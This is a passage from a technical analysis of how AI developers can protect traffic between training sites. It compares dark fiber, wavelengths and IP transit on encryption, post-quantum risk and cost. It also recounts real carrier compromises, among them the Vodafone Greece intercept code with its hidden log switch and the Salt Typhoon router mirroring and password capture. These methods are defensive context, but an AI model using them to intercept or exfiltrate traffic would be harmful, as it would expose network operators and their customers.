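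Considerably fewer people can see the traffic pattern on dark fiber, because an observer would have to tap the strand. On a carrier wavelength, the carrier's equipment usually counts the frames at the customer's port. Networks that provide IP transit often log how much traffic passes between each pair of addresses, so many people may be able to look up the pattern later.

The customer can get a similar result by sending filler whenever it has no real data to send. Encryption in the customer's own transponder does this automatically, and filler costs nothing extra on a link with fixed capacity. On link C, a constant 20 Gb/s is 216 TB a day in each direction, which could be expensive if the provider charges by use. Most customers probably have little reason to pay that much. Knowing when a large training run starts is much less valuable than having the weights, and the electricity company may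 also be able to tell.

### Who can still cut the link

Encryption doesn't stop the carrier from interrupting service. With a wavelength or a routed service, the carrier can turn off the customer's port remotely. With dark fiber, it can't turn off the customer's transponders, but it may still control the power to the huts and the connection panels inside them, and it decides how fast to repair a cut. A second route through different buildings, run by a different carrier, would usually do more to keep the sites connected than dark fiber would.

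Encryptors add another point of failure. To be secure, they must block traffic they can't encrypt, so a faulty encryptor stops the link just as a cut does.

### Flaws in the encryptor

An encryptor could have a software bug or generate keys that are easy to guess, or someone could have tampered with it before delivery. A compromised encryptor could leak only the 32-byte key, hidden in parts of the traffic that are supposed to look random. Anyone with a recording of the traffic could then decrypt everything sent with that key.

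Dark fiber gives attackers fewer chances to exploit such a flaw. Anyone on the Internet can send packets to link C's encryptors and look for weaknesses, but an attacker needs access to the path to reach encryptors on an optical link. A carrier wavelength also keeps out attackers on the Internet, though not an intruder in the carrier's network. Neither dark fiber nor a wavelength helps if the attacker gets in through the customer's own management network.

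### What official and expert guidance asks for

The US National Security Agency's Commercial Solutions for Classified program allows government users to send classified information over untrusted networks, including the Internet, if they use two independent layers of commercial encryption. One encryptor encrypts the data and another encrypts the result, so an attacker who defeats one layer must still defeat the other. If the outer layer works, it also keeps an attacker from reading anything that a compromised inner encryptor has hidden in its output.

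This strongly supports the view that customers can do without their own fiber. However, the program requires users to choose components from an NSA list, follow the agency's designs and register the result. An AI developer can copy the two layers without getting the same checks.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) use the same two-layer rule in their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* but are less confident in it. SL5 (Security Level 5) is meant to withstand the most capable states, and the draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It requires every link between facilities to have at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. Each must be validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment.

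Two layers of encryption, each with an encryptor at both ends, put four encryptors in a row. If each worked 99.99% of the time and failed independently, encryptor failures alone would take the link down for about 3.5 hours a year. If one encryptor could handle 400 Gb/s, link A would need 16. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how to arrange spares for encryptors that block traffic when they fail.

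#### Stricter rules for weights

The SL5 rules are much stricter for weight enclaves, the isolated parts of the network where systems have direct access to the most sensitive models. All enclave traffic that leaves the secure zone must travel over physically protected lines, such as hardened conduit with alarms, even if it is encrypted. US rules for secure government rooms normally require such lines only for unencrypted traffic. The physical protection makes it harder to record ciphertext or tamper with the line. Protecting a line this way is feasible between neighboring buildings, but hardly feasible over link A's 1,100 km.

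Each enclave must also fit within one facility, and enclaves may not have direct network links to each other. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set the limit, but at about 0.5 megabits per second, roughly a three-millionth of Link A's speed, 2 TB would take a year to leave.

Link A would therefore fail the draft standard if it carried synchronization traffic for such a model, even if the customer owned the entire cable. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across distant sites may be infeasible under these rules. As a speculative example, they suggest reinforcement learning in which couriers carry gradients between sites once a day. Two terabytes a day averages 185 megabits per second, less than a hundredth of link C's capacity.

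A speed limit guards against theft from inside, which encryption can't prevent because an encryptor will also encrypt stolen weights. The ban on direct links therefore doesn't show that encryption fails. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can be secured against states at all, even with several validated encryptors in series. They also leave open whether FIPS equipment is good enough, or whether developers would need the more strictly certified encryptors that the NSA reserves for government and its contractors.

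The draft's requirements for AI chips also matter for link C. They call for accelerators that decrypt data only inside the chip, out of reach of the computer around it. According to the draft, current products fall short, and their makers' security claims exclude physical attacks, which the owner of a rented cluster would be well placed to carry out.

#### NIST's draft

In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-239, a draft on AI data center security, which the law firm Wiley Rein summarizes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST warns that training across data centers relies on public high-speed networks, where attackers can intercept traffic or insert themselves between the two ends. Its recommendations include end-to-end encryption and, in some cases, complete physical separation from other networks.

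The draft is voluntary, but Wiley Rein expects that such guidance may later appear in government contracts. The draft supports encrypting all three example links, but is too general to settle whether a customer should also pay for dark fiber. An older NIST text, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, addresses carriers more directly and warns that shared telecommunications services may increase risk regardless of the security terms in the contract.

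### Recording now and decrypting later

In a press release of December 2, 2026, the NSA stated that adversaries already record encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later.

The weak point is the key exchange. Most links use methods based on elliptic curves or similar mathematics, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break these methods. Someone who had recorded the key exchange could then calculate the session key and decrypt the data. AES is much less vulnerable to quantum computers, particularly with 256-bit keys.

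Frequent key changes give little protection against this. If keys change every hour and a complete set of model fragments is sent every two minutes, an eavesdropper who broke one key exchange could still read about 30 sets.

#### Moving to post-quantum key exchange

NIST has standardized methods that should resist quantum computers, including ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for the digital signatures that prove identity. Replacing the key exchange is more urgent, because a forged signature lets an attacker impersonate a site from then on but doesn't decrypt traffic recorded earlier, as long as the session keys came from a separate key exchange.

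The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) recommends the same order in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He advises moving first to hybrids, which combine ML-KEM with an older method so that an attacker has to break both. But he no longer thinks signatures can wait long. Replacing them is hard on the web, where an attacker could exploit any old certificate that a system still trusts. It should be easier on a private link, because the customer controls both ends and needs only a few certificates.

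A secret carried between the sites by hand can add protection if the encryptors mix it into each session key. It shouldn't be the only source of the keys, because anyone who later stole it might be able to decrypt all previously recorded traffic.

#### What the December 2026 findings mean for a link

The switch became more urgent on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly reported that researchers at each company had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that secure the Internet. The flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner.

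The statement doesn't name the affected methods or describe how much computing an attack would take. The remedy is to replace key exchange and signatures, so the problem is probably in those and not in AES. Valsorda studied which methods the NSA had told operators of classified systems to look for, and concluded in a December 2 post that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

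Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. Earlier NSA guidance already preferred the same alternatives, so the agency might have published a similar list without any new attack. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the list alone, but there is some other evidence for Valsorda's view. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of these curves, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people, so the attack may not be practical yet.

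A customer doesn't need to know who is right before changing its key exchange, as Hurst also points out. It also shouldn't take too much comfort from official reassurance. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued by the White House cyber office and two other US agencies, ruled out only an "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests that this wording could fit an attack that only a few organizations can afford. A state might pay for such an attack to obtain something as valuable as the weights of a leading AI model.

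The joint statement has several consequences for a link between training sites:

- Traffic that someone has already recorded may be at risk if the link used an affected key exchange. Upgrading the encryptors protects only later traffic.
- Two encryptors from different suppliers can share the weakness if both use the same mathematics. At least one layer should use post-quantum key exchange, and preferably both.
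- Nothing in the statement suggests that anyone has decrypted traffic between training sites, or that links already using ML-KEM need a different key exchange.
- It gives no reason to replace a wavelength with dark fiber instead of upgrading the encryption, which is likely to be quicker and protects against eavesdroppers anywhere on the path.

AI has also helped find an attack on a weakened form of AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which affects no system in use. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, it applies to AES-128 reduced to seven rounds of scrambling. Full AES-128 has ten rounds, and AES with 32-byte keys has fourteen.

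#### What dark fiber adds

Dark fiber makes encrypted traffic harder to collect, but no harder to decrypt once collected. This helps most with traffic sent before an encryption upgrade, because the customer can no longer change how it was encrypted. If a developer used an older key exchange over the Internet for years, someone could have recorded its traffic on any of many networks. If it used dark fiber, they would have had to tap the route at the time. In either case, the developer should replace any passwords and long-lived keys that crossed the link. It can't replace weights or training data in the same way, so they stay exposed for as long as they are valuable.

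A customer buying encryptors now should also check how the devices verify software updates. The NSA warns that the signature methods built into hardware may be impossible to change after purchase. If an attacker learned to forge those signatures, they could install malicious software even on an encryptor that used ML-KEM for its traffic, and the customer might have to replace the device.

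## Capacity, cost and the point at which dark fiber pays

If a customer encrypts its own traffic well, the choice between dark fiber and a carrier's wavelength depends largely on cost. Carriers price wavelengths mainly by capacity, so the bill grows with each channel. They price dark fiber by distance, and the customer pays the same for the strands whether it lights one channel or all of them. Wavelengths are therefore cheaper for small amounts of capacity and dark fiber for large amounts. The point where the costs cross is hard to find because carriers rarely publish their fiber prices.

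### What one fiber pair carries

A pair of strands with 64 channels of 400 Gb/s each carries 25.6 Tb/s. Link A needs only four of them and link B needs one, so most of a leased pair's capacity would go unused on either link.

Total capacity rises less than in proportion to channel speed, because faster channels take up more spectrum. Ordinary amplifiers cover about 4,800 gigahertz, enough for 64 channels of 75 gigahertz. The Bulgarian carrier Sofia Connect, on its *AI interconnect* service page, offers 112.5 or 150 gigahertz for an 800 Gb/s channel. At those widths, only 42 or 32 channels would fit, for a total of 33.6 or 25.6 Tb/s. Fitting the 64 channels of 800 Gb/s that Epoch AI assumes would require amplifiers that cover a wider band. The main gain from faster channels may be that the customer buys fewer transponders.

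### The break-even rule

Dark fiber comes without equipment, so the customer has to add a transponder at each end for every channel. The customer also needs amplifiers, space and power in every hut, as well as spare parts, field technicians and staff to monitor the network day and night. Apart from the transponders, these costs hardly depend on how many channels are in use, since one amplifier boosts all of them together. On link A, the customer would have to equip ten to thirteen huts before sending any data, but a fifth channel would take only two more transponders.

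Suppose that everything shared costs F a month, that the transponders for one channel cost t a month, and that a carrier charges w a month for a wavelength of the same capacity. With n channels, dark fiber costs F + nt and wavelengths cost nw. Dark fiber is cheaper when

n > F / (w − t)

If F is $50,000, t is $500 and w is $5,500, the two cost the same at ten channels, and dark fiber is cheaper from the eleventh. If w is no higher than t, dark fiber is never cheaper. The rule applies to a single pair, so above 64 channels the customer has to add the cost of another pair to F.

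By the same rule, a customer that needs four channels at those prices should turn down any dark fiber offer whose shared costs exceed $20,000 a month, unless it expects to grow or wants the fiber for security.

### Two studies that disagree

Dark fiber quotes can vary dramatically by region and route, according to *The Complete Guide to Dark Fiber Providers in 2026* from Lightyear, a company that helps businesses buy network services. The best public substitutes for a price list are two cost models from the consultancy ACG Research, both by Peter Fetterolf. They reach nearly opposite conclusions.

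*Comparing Total Cost of Ownership for Dark Fiber, Carrier Ethernet, and Wavelength* (Fetterolf, 2025) recommends dark fiber for most high-capacity links. Cisco published the study and sells the optics that the study assumes the customer will use. In 2026 Fetterolf compared three Lumen services and found dark fiber the most expensive under typical assumptions. That paper ends by telling readers to contact their Lumen team. Neither study names a sponsor.

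| | 2025, published by Cisco | 2026, on Lumen's services |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Three sites, on average 50, 200 or 500 km apart | One link of 422 miles (679 km), or a three-city ring of 5,995 miles (9,650 km) |
| Period | 3 years | 5 years; also 15 years for the ring |
| Capacity | 10 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s | 400 Gb/s to 60 Tb/s |
| Optics | Plugged directly into the routers | A separate optical system |
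| Staff | Included, amount not stated | $200,000 a month for an operations center |
| Wavelengths cheapest | Below about 100 Gb/s at 50 km, 200 to 400 Gb/s at 200 km, 800 Gb/s at 500 km | Below about 5 Tb/s on the link, 20 Tb/s on the ring |

In the 2025 model, dark fiber's cost advantage shrinks quickly with distance. For a customer that needs more than 400 Gb/s, dark fiber costs 55% less than wavelengths at 50 km and 30% less at 200 km, but 19% more at 500 km. Above 800 Gb/s, it costs 14% less even at 500 km. Dark fiber does best on short links, such as the 83 km route between WhiteFiber's two buildings, partly because links under 120 km need no amplifiers along the way.

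The 2026 model shows the same trend over longer distances, but distance can't explain the whole gap between the studies. A 679 km route is about a third longer than a 500 km one, but its break-even point is roughly six times as high.

Most of the rest is probably the operations center. At $200,000 a month, it would cost $7.2 million over the three years of the 2025 model. Twelve wavelengths, enough to join three sites in a ring with 1.6 Tb/s in each direction, would cost less than that at any of the current US prices used below. If the model had included staff costs anywhere near $200,000 a month, dark fiber could hardly have come out cheaper.

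In the 2026 model, the center costs $12 million over five years. The chart of five-year costs for the 422-mile link from San Jose to Los Angeles goes up only to $14 million. If the model assigns the center's whole cost to that link, staff account for at least 86% of the cost of dark fiber, and the fiber itself accounts for very little.

This also explains why the managed optical fiber network costs less than dark fiber in the 2026 results. Lumen runs the operations center itself and charges a management fee for each site and hut. The saving is up to 30% on the San Jose link and about 9% on the ring, where the fiber makes up more of the bill.

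Each assumption about staff is reasonable for some buyers. A laboratory with one long link would have to hire a team or pay another company to do the work. A hyperscaler that already monitors hundreds of links can add one at very little cost, and Fetterolf accepts that dark fiber can then come close to the cost of a managed network. A buyer should decide which case is closer to its own before interpreting either study's percentages.

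### Links A and B at current prices

#### What a wavelength costs

Lightyear collected US quotes for 100 Gb/s wavelengths over a year and found a median of $2,050 a month, with a tenth of quotes above $3,881. Cogent (2026) reported $14.8 million of wavelength revenue in the second quarter from 2,445 connections. That is about $2,000 a month per connection, close to Lightyear's median, though Cogent's figure is an average over all speeds.

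A 400 Gb/s wavelength costs less than four 100 Gb/s wavelengths. Schult (2026) found in *400G*, a market review from the research firm TeleGeography, that carriers charge 2.2 to 3.5 times their 100 Gb/s price on land routes. Multiplying the median 100 Gb/s quote by a figure near the middle of that range gives about $6,000 a month, and multiplying the 90th-percentile quote by 3.5 gives $13,600.

The higher figure may be closer for link A, because Lightyear's quotes cover circuits of all lengths and link A is long, at 1,100 km. Fetterolf's 2026 results also support the higher figure. If the operations center costs $12 million and the managed network saves at most 30%, the managed network costs at least $8.4 million over five years. At the 5 Tb/s break-even point, about 12.5 wavelengths cost the same as the managed network, so each must cost at least $11,000 a month.

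#### What the fiber costs

The San Jose chart also gives a rough upper limit on the cost of dark fiber. The total is at most $14 million, including $12 million for staff, which leaves at most $2 million for strands, huts and equipment. Over five years and 422 miles, that is about $79 per mile a month. At that rate, the shared costs of Link A, which is 684 miles long, would be about $54,000 a month without staff and $254,000 with a new operations center. A real quote could be higher, since demand for long-haul fiber has risen sharply. Transponders are assumed to cost $30,000 per channel, or $500 a month per channel over five years.

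| Link A | Wavelengths at $6,000 | Wavelengths at $13,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer already runs an operations center | Dark fiber wins from 10 channels | From 5 channels |
| Customer has to set one up | From 47 channels | From 20 channels |

Link A needs only four channels, so wavelengths are cheaper in every case. If the customer already has an operations center and wavelengths are expensive, however, dark fiber costs $56,000 a month against $54,400 for wavelengths, and a good quote for fiber would make it the cheaper option. A customer without the staff would pay $256,000 a month for dark fiber, which is a lot to pay for the small benefit of keeping a carrier's administrators away from traffic they can't decrypt.

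The training method can change this answer. Exchanging a trillion-parameter model's gradients quickly after every batch would take 64 Tb/s, which is 160 channels or three fiber pairs. Wavelengths would cost $960,000 a month at the lower price, before any volume discount, while three pairs of dark fiber with 160 sets of transponders and a new operations center would cost about $440,000. A developer that chooses a method with less frequent synchronization may therefore find it cheaper to rent wavelengths.

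#### Link B, and link C for comparison

The case for dark fiber is much weaker on link B. Schult describes Europe's land routes as highly competitive, and 400 Gb/s between Frankfurt and London costs only 2.6 times as much as 100 Gb/s. TeleGeography's *European Bandwidth Market* says that prices normally fall over the long term, though competition varies by route. Fewer carriers are likely to serve northern Norway, so the American wavelength prices may serve as a rough guide for link B.

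If the path through Sweden is 3,000 km long and fiber costs the same per kilometer as in the American estimate, the shared costs would be about $147,000 a month, excluding staff. Dark fiber would then be cheaper at 27 or more channels if a wavelength costs $6,000 a month, and at 12 or more if it costs $13,600. Link B needs only one channel, and its customer would also have to lease strands from carriers in several countries and find a way across the sea to Britain.

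IP transit is cheap for a link as small as C. TeleGeography's *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (2026) lists lowest monthly prices of $0.03 per megabit per second on a 100 Gb/s port and $0.07 on a 10 Gb/s port. At those rates, 20 Gb/s costs $600 to $1,400 a month at each end that has to buy it. The saving disappears as traffic grows, because a full 100 Gb/s would cost $3,000 a month, more than the median price of a US wavelength of that speed.

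#### Distance and the length of the contract

Halving the length of link A would roughly halve the shared costs other than staff. At the lower wavelength price, a customer with an operations center would then break even at five channels instead of ten. Wavelength prices also rise with distance, but less steeply than these costs, so the break-even point is higher on longer routes.

A longer contract spreads the cost of equipment and any up-front payment over more months. In the 2026 model this makes little difference, and even with a 15-year contract, wavelengths remain the cheapest option on the ring up to about 20 Tb/s.

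Falling prices are a bigger concern for anyone signing a long contract. Schult forecasts that 400 Gb/s wavelengths will get about 16% cheaper each year until 2032. A $6,000 wavelength would cost about $2,500 after five years, and link A's break-even point would rise from 10 channels to 27 if fiber and transponder costs stayed the same. A customer that starts at the break-even point would have to increase its traffic by about 22% a year to stay there. Many AI developers expect faster growth, but one that is unsure would do better with short wavelength contracts that it can renew at the new price. A prepaid IRU is hard to get out of if the developer later moves its training elsewhere.

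### Who is buying in 2026

The largest buyers have already passed the break-even point. Fierce Network reported that Verizon had a billion-dollar dark fiber contract with Google and expected to sign more deals by the end of the year, worth a total of several billion dollars over several years.

A buyer can't estimate a price from these totals. Peter Supino, an analyst at Wolfe Research, pointed out that Verizon gave the lifetime value of the contracts without saying how long they last. David Barden of New Street Research couldn't tell whether Verizon would be building routes or reselling fiber it already had. A buyer would also need the number of strands and the mileage to compare Google's deal with its own quote.

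*Zayo & Nvidia boost US fibre for AI infrastructure* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a joint fiber project of more than 8,000 miles between Zayo and NVIDIA, which sells most of the accelerators that these networks connect. The project includes six new long-haul routes and extra cable in ten markets where Zayo already has a network. *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Zayo plans 15,000 new route miles by 2030, including those 8,000.

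*英伟达的「地下」战役*, by 赵, reports that analysts at Needham and Wolfe Research expect NVIDIA to spend $5 billion to $10 billion on US dark fiber over three years. The network could eventually carry 7.6 petabits per second, about as much as 300 fiber pairs, each with 64 channels of 400 Gb/s. NVIDIA might lease capacity to neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in GPU rental. This would give them long-distance links without having to negotiate with a carrier, but NVIDIA would then supply both their chips and their network.

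Zayo's *The AI Bandwidth Gap Is Here* reports that hyperscalers and carriers account for 95% of long-haul dark fiber purchases from the company, and that demand doubled between 2024 and 2025. The figures come from nearly 6,000 customers of one seller, so the share may differ for other sellers. Most smaller companies probably need too few channels for dark fiber to pay, and the figures don't show that Zayo turned them away.

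### Whether a smaller laboratory can get dark fiber

Within a city, providers can often deliver dark fiber almost as quickly as a wavelength. Sofia Connect quotes 15 to 30 days for dark fiber in Sofia and 10 to 20 days for a wavelength.

Over long distances, a smaller laboratory has to find a carrier with spare strands on the whole route. Lightyear cautions that a carrier's public map doesn't prove the carrier can serve a particular address, so the customer has to ask about each site. Sofia Connect doesn't offer long-haul dark fiber yet. Its first long route, to Kalotina on the Serbian border, is due in mid-2027. Sofia Connect's *Dark Fiber* says that partners will supply the fiber from there to Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Marseille, so a customer would depend on companies it hadn't chosen.

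The wait for dark fiber is also much longer. A large IRU contract can take months to negotiate, and the customer then has to equip the huts. Zhao estimates that bringing it into commercial use usually takes 18 to 36 months. If no cable exists, the laboratory has to wait for someone to build one, and a carrier is more likely to build for a customer that wants hundreds of strands than for one that wants two.

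Wavelengths are far easier to get than dark fiber. Cogent offers them at speeds up to 400 Gb/s in 1,137 locations and delivers in about 30 days. Schult notes that even companies building their own networks typically start by leasing 400 Gb/s wavelengths. For link A, a laboratory could rent four wavelengths while it looked for dark fiber, and keep them as a backup if it later switched to fiber.

The customer can also cause delays. Lightwave's *Cogent sees a nearly 5K wavelength services customer site opportunity funnel* describes a case where Cogent set up almost 100 wavelengths in seven days, but the customer wasn't ready to accept them. Customers usually have to order a cross-connect, the cable inside the data center that joins their equipment to the carrier's, and sometimes the optics for their own routers. A laboratory in a hurry can save time by ordering these when it orders the wavelength.

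## Judging the risk from carrier staff and from intruders in carrier networks

A laboratory without its own operations team saves at least $200,000 a month by renting wavelengths for link A instead of lighting dark fiber, but a carrier's staff then run the equipment. How much risk this adds depends on what those staff can do and what people in similar jobs have done before. It also depends on what intruders can do and have done, because someone who steals an engineer's password can do remotely almost everything the engineer can.

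### What each role at a carrier can do

| Role | Ordinary work | Worst use of the access |
|---|---|---|
| Network operations | Monitors the network and changes settings remotely | Copy or divert traffic on routers, turn off a port, dismiss an alarm |
| Provisioning | Assigns strands, channels and ports to each order | Look up where a customer's traffic runs, or move it to another path |
| Field technician | Splices cable and replaces equipment in huts | Attach a tap or a receiver, or cut the strand |
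| Intercept compliance | Sets up the interceptions that courts and agencies order | Start an interception that nobody ordered |
| Subcontractor | Any of these jobs, sometimes for several carriers | The same as the staff whose work they do |

Few carrier staff could steal a checkpoint from an optical link on their own. A technician can reach the cable but has to know which of several hundred strands to tap. The provisioning records show which one, but the people who keep them may never visit a hut. With IP transit, one engineer in network operations may be able to find the customer's port, set up a copy of the traffic and send it elsewhere. Dividing the work among several people therefore protects optical links better than it protects IP transit.

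Intercept staff are a special case because their job is to copy a customer's traffic without the customer noticing. Carriers usually hide these interceptions from most other employees, so colleagues are unlikely to spot an illegal one. In 2006, Italian investigators uncovered an illegal surveillance program believed to have covered more than 5,000 people. It involved a former head of security at Telecom Italia who had also handled magistrates' legitimate wiretap requests. On dark fiber, intercept staff would need a technician to attach a device to the strand.

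The risk from carrier staff depends on how many people have access as well as how honest they are. Suppose one employee in 10,000 is willing to betray a customer in any given year. If 500 people can log in to the system that controls a link, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 5% a year. With 20 people, it is 0.2%. The one-in-10,000 rate is only an illustration, but a customer can ask the carrier how many people can log in.

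### Ping Li: ten years of requests for information

In November 2024, a US court sentenced Ping Li, a telecommunications worker in Florida, to four years in prison for conspiring to act as an agent of China. According to the Department of Justice's *Florida Telecommunications and Information Technology Worker Sentenced for Conspiring*, Li admitted working at the direction of officers of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, from at least 2012. The department doesn't name his employers, but The Record's *Former Verizon employee gets four-year sentence for sharing cyber secrets* reports that he spent two decades at Verizon before moving to the Indian company Infosys.

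The officers mostly wanted information. In 2012 they asked about members of the Falun Gong religious movement and democracy activists in the United States, and Li sent one person's name and biographical details within a week. In 2015 they asked about branch offices that his employer had opened in China. Later they asked about training materials, his new employer and hacking incidents at US companies. The Department of Justice describes no interception of customer traffic, so the case is not evidence that a Chinese agent at a carrier has tapped a link.

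The case is relevant because it went on for years and the requests were ordinary. The last request the department describes dates from June 2022, ten years after the first. An employee who looks up a list of offices is unlikely to set off an alarm, and the same is probably true of one who looks up a fiber route, the address of a hut or the date of the next maintenance visit.

This kind of information would help an adversary most on dark fiber, where finding the right strand is much of the work of tapping the link. For a wavelength, an employee could also report which equipment carries the channel and who administers it. For IP transit, an employee could name only the routers in their own company's network that the customer's packets pass through. None of this reveals the traffic. Encryption wouldn't stop an employee from passing on the information, but an adversary who used it to tap the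 link would get only ciphertext.

### Muhammad Fahd: bribes that led to stolen passwords

AT&T sold phones at a discount or in installments and locked them to its network until the customer had paid. Muhammad Fahd bribed AT&T employees to unlock them early, according to the Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. His scheme had nothing to do with espionage. In 2012, he contacted the first employee through Facebook under a false name and asked that person to recruit others. The employees worked at a call center in Bothell, Washington, and at first used their own logins to unlock the phones.

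In spring 2013, AT&T introduced a system that made unlocking harder, so Fahd hired a software developer. The bribed employees gave him confidential information about AT&T's computers and installed malware that captured their colleagues' network passwords. With the finished tools, Fahd could unlock phones from Pakistan. AT&T counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones and more than $201 million in losses, and a judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison.

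In the earlier indictment, which the Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* summarizes, prosecutors alleged that one insider received $428,500 over five years. That is less than 0.05% of the $1 billion budget that the SL5 draft assumes for a state's operation against an AI developer. Prosecutors also alleged that the scheme continued after AT&T dismissed some of the participants, because the remaining employees helped install the remote tools. Fahd later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

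In this case, bribery eventually let an outsider use AT&T's systems from another continent. The bribed employees didn't need senior jobs because the malware collected other people's passwords. A customer who asks only how a carrier vets its network engineers would miss this risk.

How much the same method would yield on a training link depends on whose passwords the malware captured. Call-center computers should have no connection to the systems that control routers and optical equipment, and nothing in the case indicates that Fahd reached those. Suppose, however, that he had captured a network engineer's password:

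- On IP transit, he could have copied the customer's packets, though encryption would have left him with little more than the traffic pattern.
- On a carrier wavelength, he could have turned off the channel or moved it. Whether he could have copied it would have depended on the equipment, and encryption would have made the copy useless.
- On dark fiber, he could have read the route records and perhaps unlocked a hut, but he couldn't have copied anything from Pakistan, encrypted or not.

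### Vodafone Greece: a built-in intercept function

From August 2004 to March 2005, unknown people used the wiretapping function built into Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the operation in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and technical documents.

The phone switches came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson, whose design split lawful interception into two parts. Software inside the switch copied a call to a second line. A separate management program let authorized staff request a wiretap and kept a record of each request. An auditor could compare the wiretaps in the switch with the recorded requests, and a wiretap with no matching request was probably illegal.

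A routine upgrade in early 2003 had installed the copying software on Vodafone's switches, but Vodafone hadn't bought the management program. The network could therefore intercept calls but had no list of requests to compare them with. The intruders added about 6,500 lines of code to four switches. Their code started wiretaps directly, stored the target numbers in a hidden part of the memory and sent a copy of each tapped call to prepaid phones. It also altered the commands that technicians used to list the active software. Typing six spaces after an administrator's command switched off the log.

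Vodafone found the code only because the intruders made a mistake. In January 2005, they updated their software in a way that stopped some text messages from being delivered, and Ericsson traced the fault. Vodafone removed the code at once, which warned the intruders. Routine operations destroyed much of the remaining evidence. The switches kept their transaction logs for only five days, an upgrade erased the access records on two of three servers, and Vodafone destroyed old visitor books on schedule. The Greek communications privacy authority fined the company €76 million.

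#### Who did it

Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of an insider. Inside help would have made the early stages much easier, but the intruders could have worked remotely. People outside Vodafone also had the skills, because a Greek company had written much of Ericsson's switch software under contract. One of the four switches stood on that company's campus. Suspicion later fell on US intelligence, and The Intercept (2015) investigated that theory. Knowing who did it would help a customer little, because an employee, a contractor or a foreign agency could have used the same function.

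#### The same method on a training link

Large carrier routers often have intercept functions too, so IP transit comes closest to the Greek case. An intruder could use these functions to copy traffic for one customer's addresses and hide the copying from the carrier's staff. On a carrier wavelength, an intruder could copy traffic using the equipment's ability to send a signal over two routes. Such an intruder could not copy traffic on dark fiber, even if it were unencrypted.

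Data volume would be a bigger problem for the intruder than it was in Greece. A phone call uses about 64 kilobits per second, so 100 simultaneous calls need about 6.4 megabits per second. Link C carries about 3,000 times as much at full speed. The Greek intruders could send their copies as ordinary phone calls, but someone copying all the traffic on a training link would have to find as much spare capacity as that traffic uses.

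The Greek operation would have failed if customers had encrypted their own calls. The calls were encrypted on the radio link between the phone and the base station, but not inside Vodafone's network, where the intruders copied them. Encryption that a carrier sells with a wavelength also leaves data exposed to intruders inside the carrier's network.

Dark fiber customers can also repeat Vodafone's mistake on their own routers, which may include mirroring or intercept functions that the customer never uses and so never checks. Removing or disabling these functions, and regularly looking for copies of traffic that nobody requested, costs much less than replacing the link.

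### Salt Typhoon: intruders in many carriers at once

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a hacking group that the US government links to China. The group broke into telecommunications companies in several countries, apparently without needing help from their staff. The best official description is NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory issued jointly by agencies from 13 countries. The activity it covers only partly overlaps with what the industry calls Salt Typhoon, so some of the techniques it describes may not have been used at the US carriers in the news. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) says the findings come from investigations in several countries through July 2025.

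#### What the intruders did on routers

The intruders concentrated on the large routers in carriers' backbones and on the routers that connect carriers to their customers. They got in through publicly known flaws, one of them public since 2018, and through other avoidable weaknesses. The agencies had seen no use of previously unknown flaws, but they also say that a critical gap remains in what investigators know about how the intruders first got in.

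Once inside, the intruders changed access rules, created accounts and opened extra ways to log in. They set up tunnels, which wrap stolen data in packets that look like normal traffic. They also cleared logs or stopped routers from sending them to a central server. To reach more equipment, they recorded the traffic routers exchange when administrators log in and extracted passwords from it.

Three of the intruders' techniques apply directly to a link that carries packets. They recorded packets from the networks of particular customers, used the routers' built-in mirroring to copy traffic, and changed routes so that traffic went to machines they controlled. The first is the most important for an AI developer, because it shows that the intruders could target individual customers.

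In some cases, the intruders probably captured little data. In one intrusion, the NSA and its partners found that the intruders had set a router's capture buffer to 100, which means 100 megabytes on that type of equipment. Link C would fill that buffer in 0.04 seconds at full speed, and a 2 TB model is 20,000 times as large. Such a buffer is useful for stealing passwords but not weights. Mirroring has no such limit because the router forwards each copy immediately, though the copies still take up capacity.

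#### Which carriers, and for how long

Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that at least nine US providers were breached, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026), which summarizes other press reports, adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream and puts the total at hundreds of companies. The joint advisory confirms the activity in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand, but it describes the techniques in general terms, without tying them to particular carriers.

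Verizon, AT&T and Lumen also supply fiber to the hyperscalers, so a buyer can't avoid the problem by choosing a large and well-known carrier.

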